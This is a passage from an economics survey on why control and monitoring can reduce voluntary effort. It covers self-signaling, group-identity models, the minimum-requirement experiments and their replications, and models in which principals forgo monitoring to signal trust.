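Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), give an agent three reasons to help others: he cares about the cause, he gains materially, and helping improves his reputation. If a is how much he does, his payoff is

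(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + μ_a × E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y × E(v_y | a, y)

Here v_a is how much he cares about the cause, v_y is how much he cares about money, y is his payment per unit of activity, and C(a) is the cost of his effort. E(v_a | a, y) is someone's estimate of v_a after seeing what he did and what he earned for it, and E(v_y | a, y) is the same for v_y. The weight μ_a measures how much he wants to appear public-spirited, and μ_y measures how much he wants not to appear greedy.

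An agent can later make these estimates about himself. When he acts, he has some sense of his motives, but he may later forget them or recall them in a flattering way. He remembers his acts more reliably, so he judges himself by them. In 2011 the two economists based a general theory of identity on this idea, in which people care who they are and infer their values from their past choices.

### How a required act loses its value as evidence

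Suppose an employee can stay late to help a customer, at a cost to him of 8. His concern for customers, v, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. He also values his later estimate of v, with a weight of 0.6, so he stays if

v + 0.6 × (estimate after staying − estimate after going home) ≥ 8

If staying is voluntary, employees with v above 5 stay. Later, those who remember staying estimate their v at 7.5, and those who remember going home estimate it at 2.5. The difference of 5 is worth 3 to them, just enough to make an employee with v = 5 stay.

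Now suppose that a company rule requires him to stay on half of all such evenings, and that he later remembers staying but not whether the rule applied. If q is the chance that it applied, Bénabou and Tirole's formula for the estimate after staying is

[q × average v + (1 − q) × share who volunteer × their average v] / [q + (1 − q) × share who volunteer]

With the same volunteers as before, the estimate after staying is (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 5.8. The estimate after going home is still 2.5, so staying now improves an employee's self-image by only 3.3, which is worth 2 to him. An employee with v = 5 therefore stops volunteering. As others drop out too, the evidence weakens further, until only employees with v above about 6.4 volunteer. When the rule does not apply, 36% stay instead of 50%.

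The rule still raises the share who stay across all evenings from 50% to 68%, but that share would have been 75% if employees had kept volunteering at the same rate. The shortfall depends on employees forgetting which evenings were voluntary. If they remembered, those evenings would be as good evidence as before, and half of the employees would still volunteer.

Penalties can weaken the evidence even if the agent remembers them, because he may not know how much they influenced him. Bénabou and Tirole treat a penalty for each unit left undone like a payment for each unit done, so y can stand for either. Suppose that v_a and v_y follow independent bell curves with the same spread and averages of 2 and 1, and that C(a) = a²/2, μ_a = 4 and μ_y = 0. Average effort is then 2 + y + 4/(1 + y²).

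| Penalty per unit (y) | Rise in his estimate of v_a from one more unit of effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6.2 |

A moderate penalty lowers effort on the task it covers, which a bonus never does in the same economists' 2003 model. The underlying idea is what psychologists call the overjustification effect, in which a person who has an outside reason to do something attributes it less to his own interest. The result requires uncertainty about how much the agent minds the penalty (v_y) as well as about his interest in the task (v_a). If everyone minded the penalty equally, the agent could allow for its effect and learn as much about v_a from his effort as before.

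This theory does not easily explain the minimum-requirement game. A generous agent has to give more when there is a minimum to set himself apart from selfish ones, as in the esteem model when a coin toss sets the minimum. If a good opinion of himself is worth 30 points to him, he gives 30 when free and 40 when there is a minimum. Control would make generous agents give less only if they later remembered a gift of any size made under control as something they had to do.

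### Insiders and outsiders

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, assume that workers know what they want, but that what they want depends on the group they identify with. A worker who identifies with group c has the utility

ln(income) − e + I_c − t_c × |e\*(c) − e|

where e is his effort, I_c is his satisfaction from belonging to the group, and e\*(c) is the effort of its ideal member. He loses utility in proportion to his distance from that ideal, and t_c measures how much this matters to him. Insiders identify with the firm, and their ideal is high effort. The ideal for outsiders is to do as little as possible.

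Suppose a worker's effort can be either 0 or 0.3. Because utility depends on the logarithm of income, he needs 35% more pay to make up for the higher effort. Suppose also that t is 0.5 for everyone, I_c is zero, and he could earn 100 elsewhere with no effort. The firm sees only its revenue, which is high half the time if he makes the effort and never if he doesn't. To get the effort, it has to pay an outsider 173 on average and an insider about 137. It has to compensate the outsider for working against his ideal and for the larger gap between high and low pay needed to motivate him. A firm may therefore gain from turning outsiders into insiders. Akerlof and Kranton's main example is the US military academy at West Point, which puts new cadets through harsh rituals so that they come to see themselves above all as officers.

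In Akerlof and Kranton's (2008) model, workers whom no supervisor reports on have a third identity, neither insider nor outsider. They identify with their workgroup, which expects a middling effort. If a supervisor reports on them, they become outsiders. Akerlof and Kranton work out when a firm should accept the middling effort. The model assumes this change of identity, and the workers who change were loyal to each other beforehand, not full insiders of the firm.

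To continue the example, let the workgroup's ideal effort be 0.2, which produces high revenue 45% of the time. If a supervisor can prove that a worker made no effort, the firm can cut his wage to 50. Akerlof and Kranton let a supervised worker choose only between full effort and none. This favors supervision, because the firm would have to pay more for full effort if he could also choose the middling level. The cheapest wages are then as follows.

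| Policy | Effort | Chance of high revenue | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | 0.3 | 50% | 157 to 173 |
| Leave the workgroup alone and accept its norm | 0.2 | 45% | 123 |
| Leave the workgroup alone but pay for full effort | 0.3 | 50% | 334 |

The wage under supervision is lowest when the supervisor can often prove shirking, because the firm then has less need to tie pay to revenue. Without supervision, the firm must pay very large bonuses to get full effort, because revenue is high almost as often when workers only meet their workgroup's norm.

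Leaving the workgroup alone is more profitable if

saving in average wages > (0.50 − 0.45) × (high revenue − low revenue)

If high revenue exceeds low revenue by 800, the firm loses 40 by accepting the workgroup's norm. If the supervisor can prove shirking less than 20% of the time, accepting the norm saves more than 40 in wages, so the firm is better off without him, even though he costs nothing in this example. Akerlof and Kranton show that their model has such a threshold more generally.

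Supervised workers in the table work harder than those left to their workgroup's norm, so the harm from supervision is a higher wage bill. A firm that began to supervise without changing its pay would lose either effort or workers.

### What the two theories assume

| | Self-signaling | Group identity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent unsure of his own values? | Yes, at least later | No |
| Does he need to remember his acts? | Yes, better than his motives | No |
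| What does he want, besides income and ease? | To think well of himself | To live up to his group's ideal |
| Does control change his preferences? | No | Yes, by assumption |
| Must he infer anything about the principal? | No | No |

Neither theory involves such an inference, so under both, control can have a hidden cost even when the agent knows that the principal had no choice about it. Both theories also allow a hidden cost among experienced workers, so von Siemens's proposed test could not distinguish them from his kindness model.

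### Evidence from workplaces

Akerlof and Kranton support their assumption with sociologists' accounts of factories. In 1931 the Western Electric Company put a small group of workers in a separate room so that researchers could observe them. The group had two inspectors for most of the study. One, Allen, knew the workers were holding back output and breaking rules but said nothing, and they kept to their own norm. The other, Mazmanian, enforced the rules strictly. The workers tampered with his test equipment, he reported them to the personnel department, and the company eventually had to transfer him.

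At a wallboard plant near the Great Lakes, workers liked a lenient manager named Godfrey. After Godfrey died, his successor, Peele, punished workers for absences and made them ask permission to leave their stations. They became hostile and resisted his policies.

These cases show resentment of strict supervisors, but they do not separate a change of identity from other causes. While Mazmanian was learning to use his equipment, he slowed the workers down and denied them credit for the lost time. He was also 40 and had been to college, while they were in their early twenties and had not. Peele stopped workers from signing in early to collect overtime, and anyone might resent that. Akerlof and Kranton also acknowledge that workers who keep to a group norm out of loyalty behave the same way as workers who cooperate because they expect to keep dealing with each other.

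### Experiments on image and group membership

The clearest quantitative evidence on image concerns payment rather than control. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor program.

| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
| About $7, which the donor could give to charity | 53% | 33% |

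The theory fits the women's responses well. Payment makes it less clear why someone gave blood, and the option to donate the money removes that doubt. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about appearing compassionate, which would explain why the men's responses changed so little. But the experiment does not show whether the women cared about their own opinion of themselves or other people's opinion of them.

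An experiment by Dana and colleagues, which Bénabou and Tirole also cite, provides better evidence for a private motive. It let people avoid learning how their choices affected others. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then acted selfishly. Bénabou and Henkel's survey of research on self-image covers many experiments on this kind of avoidance and the difficulties of proving that self-image is the cause.

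Masella, Meier and Zahn (2012), in *Incentives and Group Identity*, tested control and group membership together. They divided 128 students in Mannheim into two groups, mainly by whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. Members of each group discussed quiz questions by online chat, and the group with the better average score won €8 per person. The students then played a version of the minimum-requirement game. The agent had 24 points, the principal received three times what the agent gave, and she could require him to give at least 1 point. Each agent faced a principal from his own group in one round and one from the other group in another.

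| Principal's group | Given when free | Given under the minimum | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| The other | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Agents gave much more to principals from their own group, but control reduced gifts by similar amounts whether or not the principal shared their group. The difference between the two reductions is not statistically significant.

Masella and colleagues argue that this similarity conceals two opposing effects. Among agents who gave more than 1 point when free, only 21% expected control from their own group's principal, compared with 57% for the other group's. Those who did not expect control reacted to it more strongly. But among agents with the same expectation, control by the other group's principal had the larger effect:

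| Principal's group | Average fall if agent expected control | Average fall if he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| The other | 1.3 | 2.6 |

They call the difference between the rows a hostility effect, but it is only weakly significant in their main analysis. The role of expectations is also uncertain, because agents stated their expectations after choosing their gifts and earned nothing for accuracy. An agent who had already decided to cut his gift sharply may have described the control as unexpected to justify himself.

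The experiment offers little support for the idea that control works by turning insiders into outsiders. If it did, control should have less effect on an agent facing the other group's principal, since he is an outsider from the start, but the fall was about as large as for insiders. Because the experimenters assigned the groups beforehand, the results show how membership affects the response to control but cannot directly show whether control changes which group people identify with.

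A plain dislike of being restricted could explain much of this evidence. Agents might resent any restriction, and resent it more from a rival. But resentment would lead an agent to give less only if it made him care less about the principal's payoff or want to hurt her. If the minimum just lowered his utility by 5 whatever he gave, the amount that was best for him before would still be best.

A minimum set by a coin toss could not separate this dislike from self-signaling, since an agent might resent the restriction itself, whoever imposed it. A better test would vary what he can later conclude about himself, as the option of giving the money to charity did for blood donors. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* takes a related approach to unwanted help by varying what the person who interferes learns. It distinguishes people who want to show that they could have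 solved a problem themselves, people who want to have solved it themselves, and people who want to show that they dislike interference. An organization could acknowledge the first group's competence and the second group's contribution, but it would have to respect the third group's wish to be left alone.

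## Do experiments show that the signal lowers effort?

If agents react to what the principal's choice reveals, the same minimum should do much less harm when someone else sets it, but if they simply dislike being restricted, it should do as much harm whoever sets it. Several experiments, most of them based on Falk and Kosfeld's game, have therefore varied who sets the minimum.

### Falk and Kosfeld's results

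Falk and Kosfeld's study had 804 participants. In the three main treatments, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, respectively, and agents stated what they would give with and without it. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) used the original data to calculate the 95% confidence intervals shown in the table.

| Minimum | Given when free | Given under the minimum | Fall (95% interval) | Agents who gave less under the minimum |
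|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 (8.5 to 17.4) | 64% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.2) | 57% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 1.3 (−3.1 to 5.7) | 42% |

Principals who set a minimum of 5 earned about 24 points on average, compared with 50 without it. A minimum of 20 made little difference to their income, because many agents still gave less under it but those who would have given little had to give more.

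When the minimum was 10, a quarter of agents gave more if the principal imposed it than if the principal left them free to choose. Most of them would presumably have given less than 10 otherwise. Only 29% of principals in that treatment imposed the minimum.

Falk and Kosfeld also asked principals how much effort they expected. Principals who imposed the minimum expected less from unrestricted agents than other principals did, as signaling models require. But principals weren't paid for accurate answers, so some may have stated an expectation that justified their choice.

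Agents who gave less when the principal set a minimum most often described control as distrust or as a lack of autonomy. These two answers fit different explanations, and an agent can easily feel both distrusted and restricted. Asking agents what they thought the principal expected has the same weakness as in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, because the belief may result from the choice rather than cause it.

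### A minimum set by the experimenter

In another treatment, Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum of 10 themselves, so the agent chose a number from 10 to 120 and the principal made no decision. According to Burdin and colleagues' summary, the median gift did not differ significantly from that of free agents in the main treatment, and agents gave significantly more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum.

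So the restricted range alone does not seem to explain the fall in effort. It matters that the principal chose it. But her choice reveals something about her beliefs, treats the agent well or badly, and takes away options he could have had. A minimum set by the experimenter removes all three at once. An agent who hates being restricted has little to resent in this treatment, because nobody has taken anything from him.

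Burdin and colleagues raise two further problems. When the range starts at 10, a gift of 10 is the least anyone can give, which may change what looks generous. Agents in this treatment also made only one choice, while those in the main treatment stated amounts for both cases and may have felt prompted to make them different. The second problem is probably minor, because *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) reports that Falk and Kosfeld's main result also held when agents responded only to the principal's actual decision.

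### What can a stranger's control express?

Agents in these experiments have no reason to think that control reflects the principal's opinion of them personally. Sliwka takes this as support for the view that agents learn about a social norm.

However, the esteem and guilt models do not require the principal to judge the agent personally either. In the esteem model, control reveals the principal's character, which the agent can judge even if she knows nothing about him. In the guilt model, he cares about what she expects of him, and she can expect of him what she would expect of any stranger. Anonymity rules out only that she has singled him out, so he may still resent being treated as if he were probably selfish.

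Being singled out may add to the effect when people know each other. *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* (De Chiara, Engl and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which people reacted worse to control when the relationship was less anonymous and lasted several rounds. It also cites Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's finding that people reacted more strongly in a laboratory than over the internet. Experiments with strangers may therefore understate how much control reduces voluntary effort in a small office.

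### Attempts to repeat the result

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran the largest set of replications in *Hidden costs of control*, repeating the low and medium minimums four times with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. With a minimum of 10, between 41% and 45% of their agents gave less when restricted, compared with 57% of Falk and Kosfeld's.

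Schnedler and Vadovic also found a hidden cost, but average effort in their experiment was slightly higher under control. Hagemann reported in 2007 that control had no significant effect on average effort, although average effort fell by 5.3 points, almost as much as the 5.5 points in the original experiment. As Kessler and Leider point out, Hagemann had only 30 agents in each treatment, which may have been too few to detect a fall of that size.

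Hagemann did find that free agents gave more when the instructions said the principal could "force" them to give points than when they said she could "constrain" them. Hagemann concluded that participants in the original experiment may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Burdin and colleagues repeated the game with 38 pairs of students in Massachusetts. The average gift fell from 21.2 points to 17.5 under a minimum of 10. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −0.7 to 8.2, so it includes both zero and the original result. The average conceals large changes in both directions:

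| Agents | Share | Given when free | Given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave less under the minimum | 42% | 36.2 | 18.8 |
| Gave the same | 21% | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Gave more under the minimum | 37% | 1.9 | 11.6 |

Averaged over all 38 agents, the first group's reaction subtracted 7.3 points and the last group's added 3.6. The hidden cost of control has therefore proved fairly robust, but the net effect depends on how many people would give almost nothing without control, which varies from one group of students to another.

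Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also repeated Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asked people how hard they would work in imaginary jobs, and its results did replicate. To find out why the game results had not, the team ran the game again with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. The hidden costs of control then significantly outweighed its benefits. People seem readier to punish control, or to reward freedom, when it costs them nothing, so surveys about monitoring at work may exaggerate how much it reduces effort.

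### When a third party decides

Burdin and colleagues also ran a version with 53 groups of three. The third person received a fixed $5 and decided whether the minimum of 10 would apply, while the principal had no say. Unlike in Falk and Kosfeld's treatment with a fixed minimum, someone still chose whether to restrict the agent. Agents again stated an amount for each case, with and without the minimum, so they knew that someone could limit their options.

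| Who decides | Given when free | Given under the minimum | Agents who gave less under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 21.2 | 17.5 | 16 of 38 |
| Third party | 12.9 | 18.0 | 2 of 53 |

The hidden cost of control almost disappeared when the principal did not choose whether to impose it. The difference between 16 of 38 and 2 of 53 is far too large to be due to chance.

Burdin and colleagues found that agents gave about the same under the minimum whoever had imposed it, but agents with no minimum gave more if the principal had made that choice. They conclude that agents reward trust but do not punish distrust, and therefore advise a principal to keep the power to control without using it. Falk and Kosfeld's comparison suggested the opposite, since agents gave less than usual when the principal restricted them and about the usual amount when she did not.

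The evidence for the reward interpretation is weaker than the evidence that the decision-maker matters. It rests on comparing different people, and the difference between the two groups of free agents is only just significant (p = 0.044). The third-party treatment also had more agents who gave almost nothing unless the minimum forced them to give more (55% against 37%), which could be chance. With those agents excluded, the rest gave 32.5 points when the principal left them free and 20.9 when she restricted them, but about 27 in both cases when a third party decided. This would suggest that agents both reward freedom and punish control, though only 24 agents remain in each treatment, and their own choices determined who was included.

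The two studies' results may also differ because control was rare in one and common in the other. Under Bayesian updating, an agent's possible later beliefs must average out to his initial belief, so the rarer choice must change his belief more. If 29% of principals restrict, as in Falk and Kosfeld's treatment, a restriction should lower an agent's opinion of his principal about 2.4 times as much as freedom raises it. If 63% restrict, as in Burdin and colleagues' experiment, freedom should raise it about 1.7 times as much as a restriction lowers it. The same signaling model could therefore produce what looks like punishment for control in the first experiment and reward for freedom in the second. This explanation requires agents to have guessed roughly how common control was.

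### Agreements and consent

Kessler and Leider looked for the conditions under which control costs the principal money. Their 464 main participants played 20 rounds with changing partners and roles. Before learning which of them would be the agent, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 points, an equal split. In the basic version, the principal then chose whether to impose a minimum of 4 points.

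With an agreement in place, agents gave an average of 28.9 points when free and 23.7 when a minimum was imposed. The share who gave exactly 40 fell from 56% to 41%. Some of the difference in averages could arise because different people happened to face control, but the same agent still gave 2.9 points less on average when controlled, a clearly significant fall.

Without an agreement, about two thirds or more of agents gave 4 points or less even when the principal set no minimum. There was little voluntary effort for a minimum to reduce, so imposing one raised the average. These pairs are not typical, since at least one player had declined to agree. In extra sessions where no agreement was possible, gifts averaged 16.4 without the minimum and 14.9 with it, but the difference was not significant. Kessler and Leider suggest that Falk and Kosfeld's participants arrived with a stronger norm of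 generosity than theirs did.

A higher minimum also protected the principal. When it was 10 instead of 4, agents with an agreement gave 29.5 points when free and 28.2 when restricted. Fewer gave 40 when restricted, but the minimum made up for most of the loss.

Other versions changed how the players decided on control:

- One player chose, before roles were known, whether a minimum would bind the other player if he became the agent. With an agreement, average gifts were 31.9 without the minimum and 22.8 with it.
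- One player chose a minimum that would bind whichever of them became the agent. Gifts fell by 2.3 points, which is not significant.
- A minimum applied to whoever became the agent, but only if both players asked for it. Agents gave 19.8 points if the other player had not asked for it and 22.2 if she had.

Kessler and Leider conclude that control does not lower effort when the minimum binds both players, but the evidence for this is thin. When they compare the same agent's effort with and without control, it falls by 2.3 points with a mutual minimum and by 2.9 in the basic version, and the first estimate is too imprecise to show that the two differ.

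The result for mutual consent is clearer, but it reflects more than a liking for rules people have agreed to. When neither player asked for the minimum, agents gave 27.0 points, much as in the other versions. The average of 19.8 is low because agents who had asked for the minimum gave less when their partner had not. Kessler and Leider suggest that these agents took their partner's choice as a sign that she would have given little herself. If so, leaving the agent free was bad news about the principal, because the minimum would also have applied to her as the agent.

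People's reactions to control also depended on how often they imposed it themselves. Agents who imposed the minimum in less than two thirds of their rounds as principal gave 4.5 points less when someone restricted them, while those who imposed it more often hardly reacted. The pattern held when Kessler and Leider classified people only by their first decision as principal and looked at their later behaviour, so it did not arise only because people who suffered from control learned to avoid imposing it. Someone who restricts others as a routine precaution may see little distrust in a restriction, and would then learn less about a principal who restricts him. It is equally possible that he thinks it unfair to punish her for doing what he does.

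### A supervisor or a chief executive

De Chiara and colleagues asked whether the effect of control depends on how far above the agent the controlling person is. In their experiment, 197 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, played a game with two workers, a supervisor for each and a chief executive over all four. For every point a worker gave, his supervisor received two and the chief executive one. The chief executive could require both workers to give at least 5 points or leave the decision to the supervisors.

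Workers gave 29.8 points on average when nobody restricted them, 24.3 when the chief executive did and 22.4 when their own supervisor did. The difference between the two restrictions is significant, but the chief executive's still lowered giving by about three quarters as much as the supervisor's.

De Chiara and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A rule for everyone may express less distrust of each worker. A worker may also hold the chief executive less responsible, because a supervisor might have imposed the minimum anyway, or hesitate to punish the chief executive because giving less would mainly hurt the supervisor. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. Some participants may also have varied their answers because being asked to state amounts for all three cases suggested that the amounts should differ.

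De Chiara and colleagues cite field studies by Belot and Schröder (2016) and by Herz and Zihlmann (2021) that found hidden costs of control. Field studies show whether the effect occurs in ordinary work, but its cause is harder to isolate because a worker who does less after monitoring begins may have drawn a conclusion about the task, his abilities or his prospects.

### Signal, autonomy or reciprocity?

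A plain dislike of restriction fits the evidence worst of the three explanations. If it were the cause, agents should also react to a minimum set by a third party, and almost none did. Burdin and colleagues also gave agents a standard psychological questionnaire on how much they value autonomy, and the scores did not predict who would react badly to control. They caution that the sample was small and that typing a number into a computer may not engage anyone's wish for independence. An employee who loses control over how he does his job may care much more.

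Reciprocity fits the evidence well. If agents return good or bad treatment, it should matter whether the principal made the choice herself, and it did. Von Siemens's version does not easily explain a majority of agents giving less under the minimum, but the replications make this less of a problem, because the share was below half in every one that used a minimum of 10.

The signaling explanation has to be judged model by model. Burdin and colleagues argue that their results contradict Sliwka's model, because agents should learn as much about people in general from a third party's decision as from a principal's. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the third party earned $5 whatever happened. Unless she cared about the principal's income, control was worth no more to her if she was a pessimist than if she was an optimist. The sorting condition might therefore not hold, in which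 case agents could learn little from her choice.

They also support the esteem model less than Burdin and colleagues think. The model correctly predicts that a minimum the principal did not choose will not make generous agents give less. But it also predicts that these agents will give more to stand out. Of the 29 agents who gave more under the third party's minimum, 25 gave exactly 10, so at most four can have been trying to stand out.

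Guilt aversion can explain the results if agents think the principal's own decision shows what she expects. The results fit less well with Schnedler and Vadovic's idea that control can lower expectations merely by selecting a different pattern of behavior, because a minimum set by a third party could have done that too.

Changing who decides whether to control cannot separate signaling from reciprocity, because a principal who has no choice can neither reveal her beliefs nor be kind. A better test keeps the principal's choice and changes only what she knows. Danilov and Sliwka ran such a test, and their results supported signaling for wage contracts but not for the minimum-requirement game. So there is good evidence that a principal's decision to control can lower voluntary effort. But in the minimum-requirement game, which made this effect famous, there is only weak evidence that the decision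 lowers effort by revealing her information.

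## When does it pay to give up monitoring in order to show trust?

If control reveals distrust, a principal who thinks well of her agent has a reason to forgo control even when it would be useful. *Contractual incompleteness as a signal of trust* (Herold 2010) applies this idea to written contracts. In the model, an agent is trustworthy if he is dedicated to the project. The principal is either trusting or distrusting, depending on how likely she thinks it is that the agent is trustworthy, and the agent does not know which type she is. She can propose a complete contract, with fines and other explicit incentives, or leave the contract incomplete.

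Herold shows that proposing a complete contract signals distrust. This deters the principal only if trust matters in some part of the job that no contract can cover. Suppose a publisher hires a translator. She can fine him for late chapters, but she can't write a clause that makes him care whether the jokes work. If the fines make him think she doubts his dedication, and he then takes less care over the jokes, she may do better without the fines. The principal therefore leaves the contract incomplete if she knows better than the agent how much she trusts him, and if the care she would lose is worth more to her than the punctuality she would gain. In Herold's model, the loss of trust is enough to keep a clause out of the contract, without the drafting or enforcement costs that Spier's model requires.

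The minimum-requirement game divides effort in a similar way, since anything above 10 points is up to the agent. If the principal could require 40, she would get 80 points from every agent, whatever he inferred about her.

### The price of the signal

Sliwka's conformists make it possible to calculate what showing trust is worth. The optimist from the earlier example knows that 80% of non-conformists are fair. If 10% of her agents are conformists, 72% are fair and 18% are selfish. Her average income per agent is then as follows.

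| Principal's choice | Conformists give | Her income |
|---|---|---|
| Leave agents free | 40 | 65.6 |
| Impose the minimum, if this revealed nothing | 40 | 69.2 |
| Impose the minimum, given that it reveals pessimism | 10 | 63.2 |

By showing trust, the principal loses an average of 3.6 points per agent, because 18% of agents are selfish and she gets 20 points less from each of them. But she also keeps the conformists' goodwill, which brings her 60 points more from each of them, or an average of 6 points per agent. Her net gain is 2.4 points per agent.

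The selfish agents get part of the 3.6 points, since they keep the 10 points they would otherwise have had to give. Agents gain 1.8 points on average while the principal loses 3.6, a combined loss of 1.8 points. If agents already knew what the principal knows, she could impose the minimum without alarming anyone, and this loss would disappear.

The signal has to be costly because a pessimist would otherwise send it too. Sliwka writes that trusting makes a principal more vulnerable, since her payoff then depends more on what kind of agent she has. A pessimist knows that 63% of her agents are selfish. Leaving them free would lose her 12.6 points and gain her only 6 from the conformists' goodwill, the same as an optimist would gain, so she imposes the minimum.

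Trust is believable because a pessimist would lose by showing it. An optimist who knew that every non-conformist was fair would lose nothing by leaving agents free, but they would still have good reason to believe her. Agents must also be able to see that the principal has given up control. If she could read their e-mail in secret, they could not tell whether she had given anything up to show trust.

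### When pessimists imitate trust

Once conformists make up more than 18.9% of agents, pessimists imitate optimists. At 25%, for example, a pessimist who passes for an optimist gains 15 points from conformists and loses 10.5 to selfish agents.

If the two kinds of principal are equally common, conformists learn nothing from being left free and give 40 points anyway. They would do the same if every principal imposed the minimum, and both kinds of principal would earn more that way:

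| | All principals leave agents free | All principals impose the minimum | Only this principal imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 68 | 71 | 56 |
| Pessimist | 38 | 48.5 | 33.5 |

The last column shows why principals can get stuck leaving agents free. When all the others do so, a principal who imposes the minimum looks like a pessimist and loses the conformists' goodwill. All principals therefore go without a useful restriction, and leaving agents free reveals nothing about a principal's beliefs because they all do it. Selfish agents give nothing instead of 10 points, which lowers the combined payoff of principal and agent by about 3.4 points per pair on average.

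An optimistic principal must pay a raise to set herself apart from imitators, which makes trust more expensive. In the earlier example with 30% conformists, the raise uses up more than half of what she gains by convincing agents that she is an optimist. The raise goes to the agents, so it does not reduce the two sides' combined payoff, whereas the selfish agents' missing effort does. But the principal pays it only so that agents will believe her, and it is worth paying only if conformists would otherwise act selfishly. If conformists already expect most people to be fair, she gets the same effort without the raise.

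### Trust between colleagues

A manager's trust can also affect whether her workers trust each other. Friebel and Schnedler (2007) study this in *Team Governance*. Their model, which they describe as similar in many ways to Herold's, has two workers. Committed workers care about the result, while others care only about money and ease. Everyone knows that worker A is committed, but only the manager knows whether worker B is.

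The job has a normal part, which the manager can enforce by intervening, and an extra part, which she can't. Extra effort is worthwhile only if both workers make it. Friebel and Schnedler's example is a tax expert and a programmer who write tax software together. The manager can check that the expert has listed the required functions and that the program runs, but not whether each worker has thought hard about the other's side of the work.

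To put invented numbers on this, let extra effort cost each worker 4. It adds 10 to the value of the product if both make it and 2 if only one does. A moves first, and a committed B follows his example. If p is the chance that B is committed, A makes the effort when

10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 4

so p must be at least 25%. If the manager intervenes, A infers that B is not committed and stops making the extra effort.

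Suppose B is uncommitted. If the manager intervenes, she gets B's normal work, worth 5 to her, but loses A's extra effort, worth 2. If intervening costs her 2, she gains 3 from B's work after that cost, which is more than the 2 she loses, so she intervenes. A team that she leaves alone can then conclude that B is committed. If intervening costs her 4, she gains only 1, so she leaves the team alone and A can still hope that B is committed.

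In this second case, the outcome depends on how likely A initially thinks it is that B is committed. If A puts the chance above 25%, the manager always leaves the team alone. If he puts it at 10%, always leaving the team alone would not work, because A would learn nothing from it and would not make the extra effort. In equilibrium, she leaves the team alone one time in three when B is uncommitted. When she does not intervene, A's estimate rises to exactly 25%, and he makes the extra effort half the time. Friebel and Schnedler point out two kinds of waste when managers imitate trust: uncommitted workers neglect normal work that the manager could have enforced, and committed workers spend extra effort on colleagues who will not match it.

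A cares about the product as much as before and holds back only because he expects his effort to be wasted, not because he wants to conform. If the manager could enforce the extra part too, he would welcome her intervention, since it would guarantee B's contribution. In this model, control discourages extra effort only because the manager cannot enforce that part.

The manager can also be wrong about B. If the workers choose their effort at the same time and she intervenes by mistake, a committed B realizes that A will no longer count on him, so he holds back as an uncommitted worker would. If they will work together again, he can regain A's confidence by making the extra effort alone in the first round. With the numbers above, he puts in effort of 4 for a result worth 2, but A then cooperates in the second round, which is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to him. He does it if he values the second round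 at least a third as much as the first.

### Choosing not to know

Giving up monitoring can also benefit the principal when it reveals nothing about her beliefs. *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2010) tested Aghion and Tirole's idea that a manager may choose to stay ignorant so that she can't overrule her worker. In the experiment, with 170 students in Amsterdam, a worker could pay 10 points to find out what three projects would yield, and then recommended one. The manager made the final choice. If she had paid 10 points to monitor the worker, she saw everything he had learned. Otherwise she saw only what the recommended project would yield.

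In one version, the manager's favorite project gave her 100 points and the worker 15, while the worker's favorite gave her 80 and him 100. If she monitored, he could expect her to choose her own favorite, which would leave him with 5 points after paying for the information, so he would do better not to investigate. She would then pick a project blindly and get an average of 65 points, less the 10 she had spent on monitoring. If she did not monitor, he would investigate and recommend his favorite, which she would accept, earning 80.

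In a second version, the worker got 80 points from the manager's favorite option, so he had reason to investigate even if she would overrule him, and monitoring was worth its cost. In a third, both had the same favorite, so monitoring wasted money.

| Interests | Managers who monitored | Workers who investigated without monitoring | Workers who investigated under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 29% | 89% | 99% |
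| Close | 75% | 77% | 60% |
| Far apart | 19% | 77% | 17% |

Managers mostly monitored where the theory predicts they should. When interests were far apart, a manager could expect about 74 points without monitoring and about 60 with it, based on the players' actual choices.

Both players knew all the possible payoffs, and the manager had no private information when she decided whether to monitor. If she didn't monitor, she didn't learn the actual payoffs, and this committed her to leaving the decision to the worker. A mere promise not to interfere would have been hard to believe, because managers who did know the payoffs usually overruled the worker. When interests were far apart, they chose their own favorite option 82% of the time, gaining 20 points while the worker lost 85. So if a team does better after its manager stops monitoring it, its members may have inferred only that she can no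 longer overrule them.

Monitoring did not always discourage workers. When interests were identical, monitoring made workers slightly more likely to investigate, and Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues suggest that workers took it as support. The fall from 77% to 60% when interests were close is not statistically significant. Some managers also seem to like control for its own sake. When interests were identical and managers could not verify even the recommended project's payoffs, 54% of them paid to monitor, although monitoring could not improve their choice.

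### What teams and contracts show

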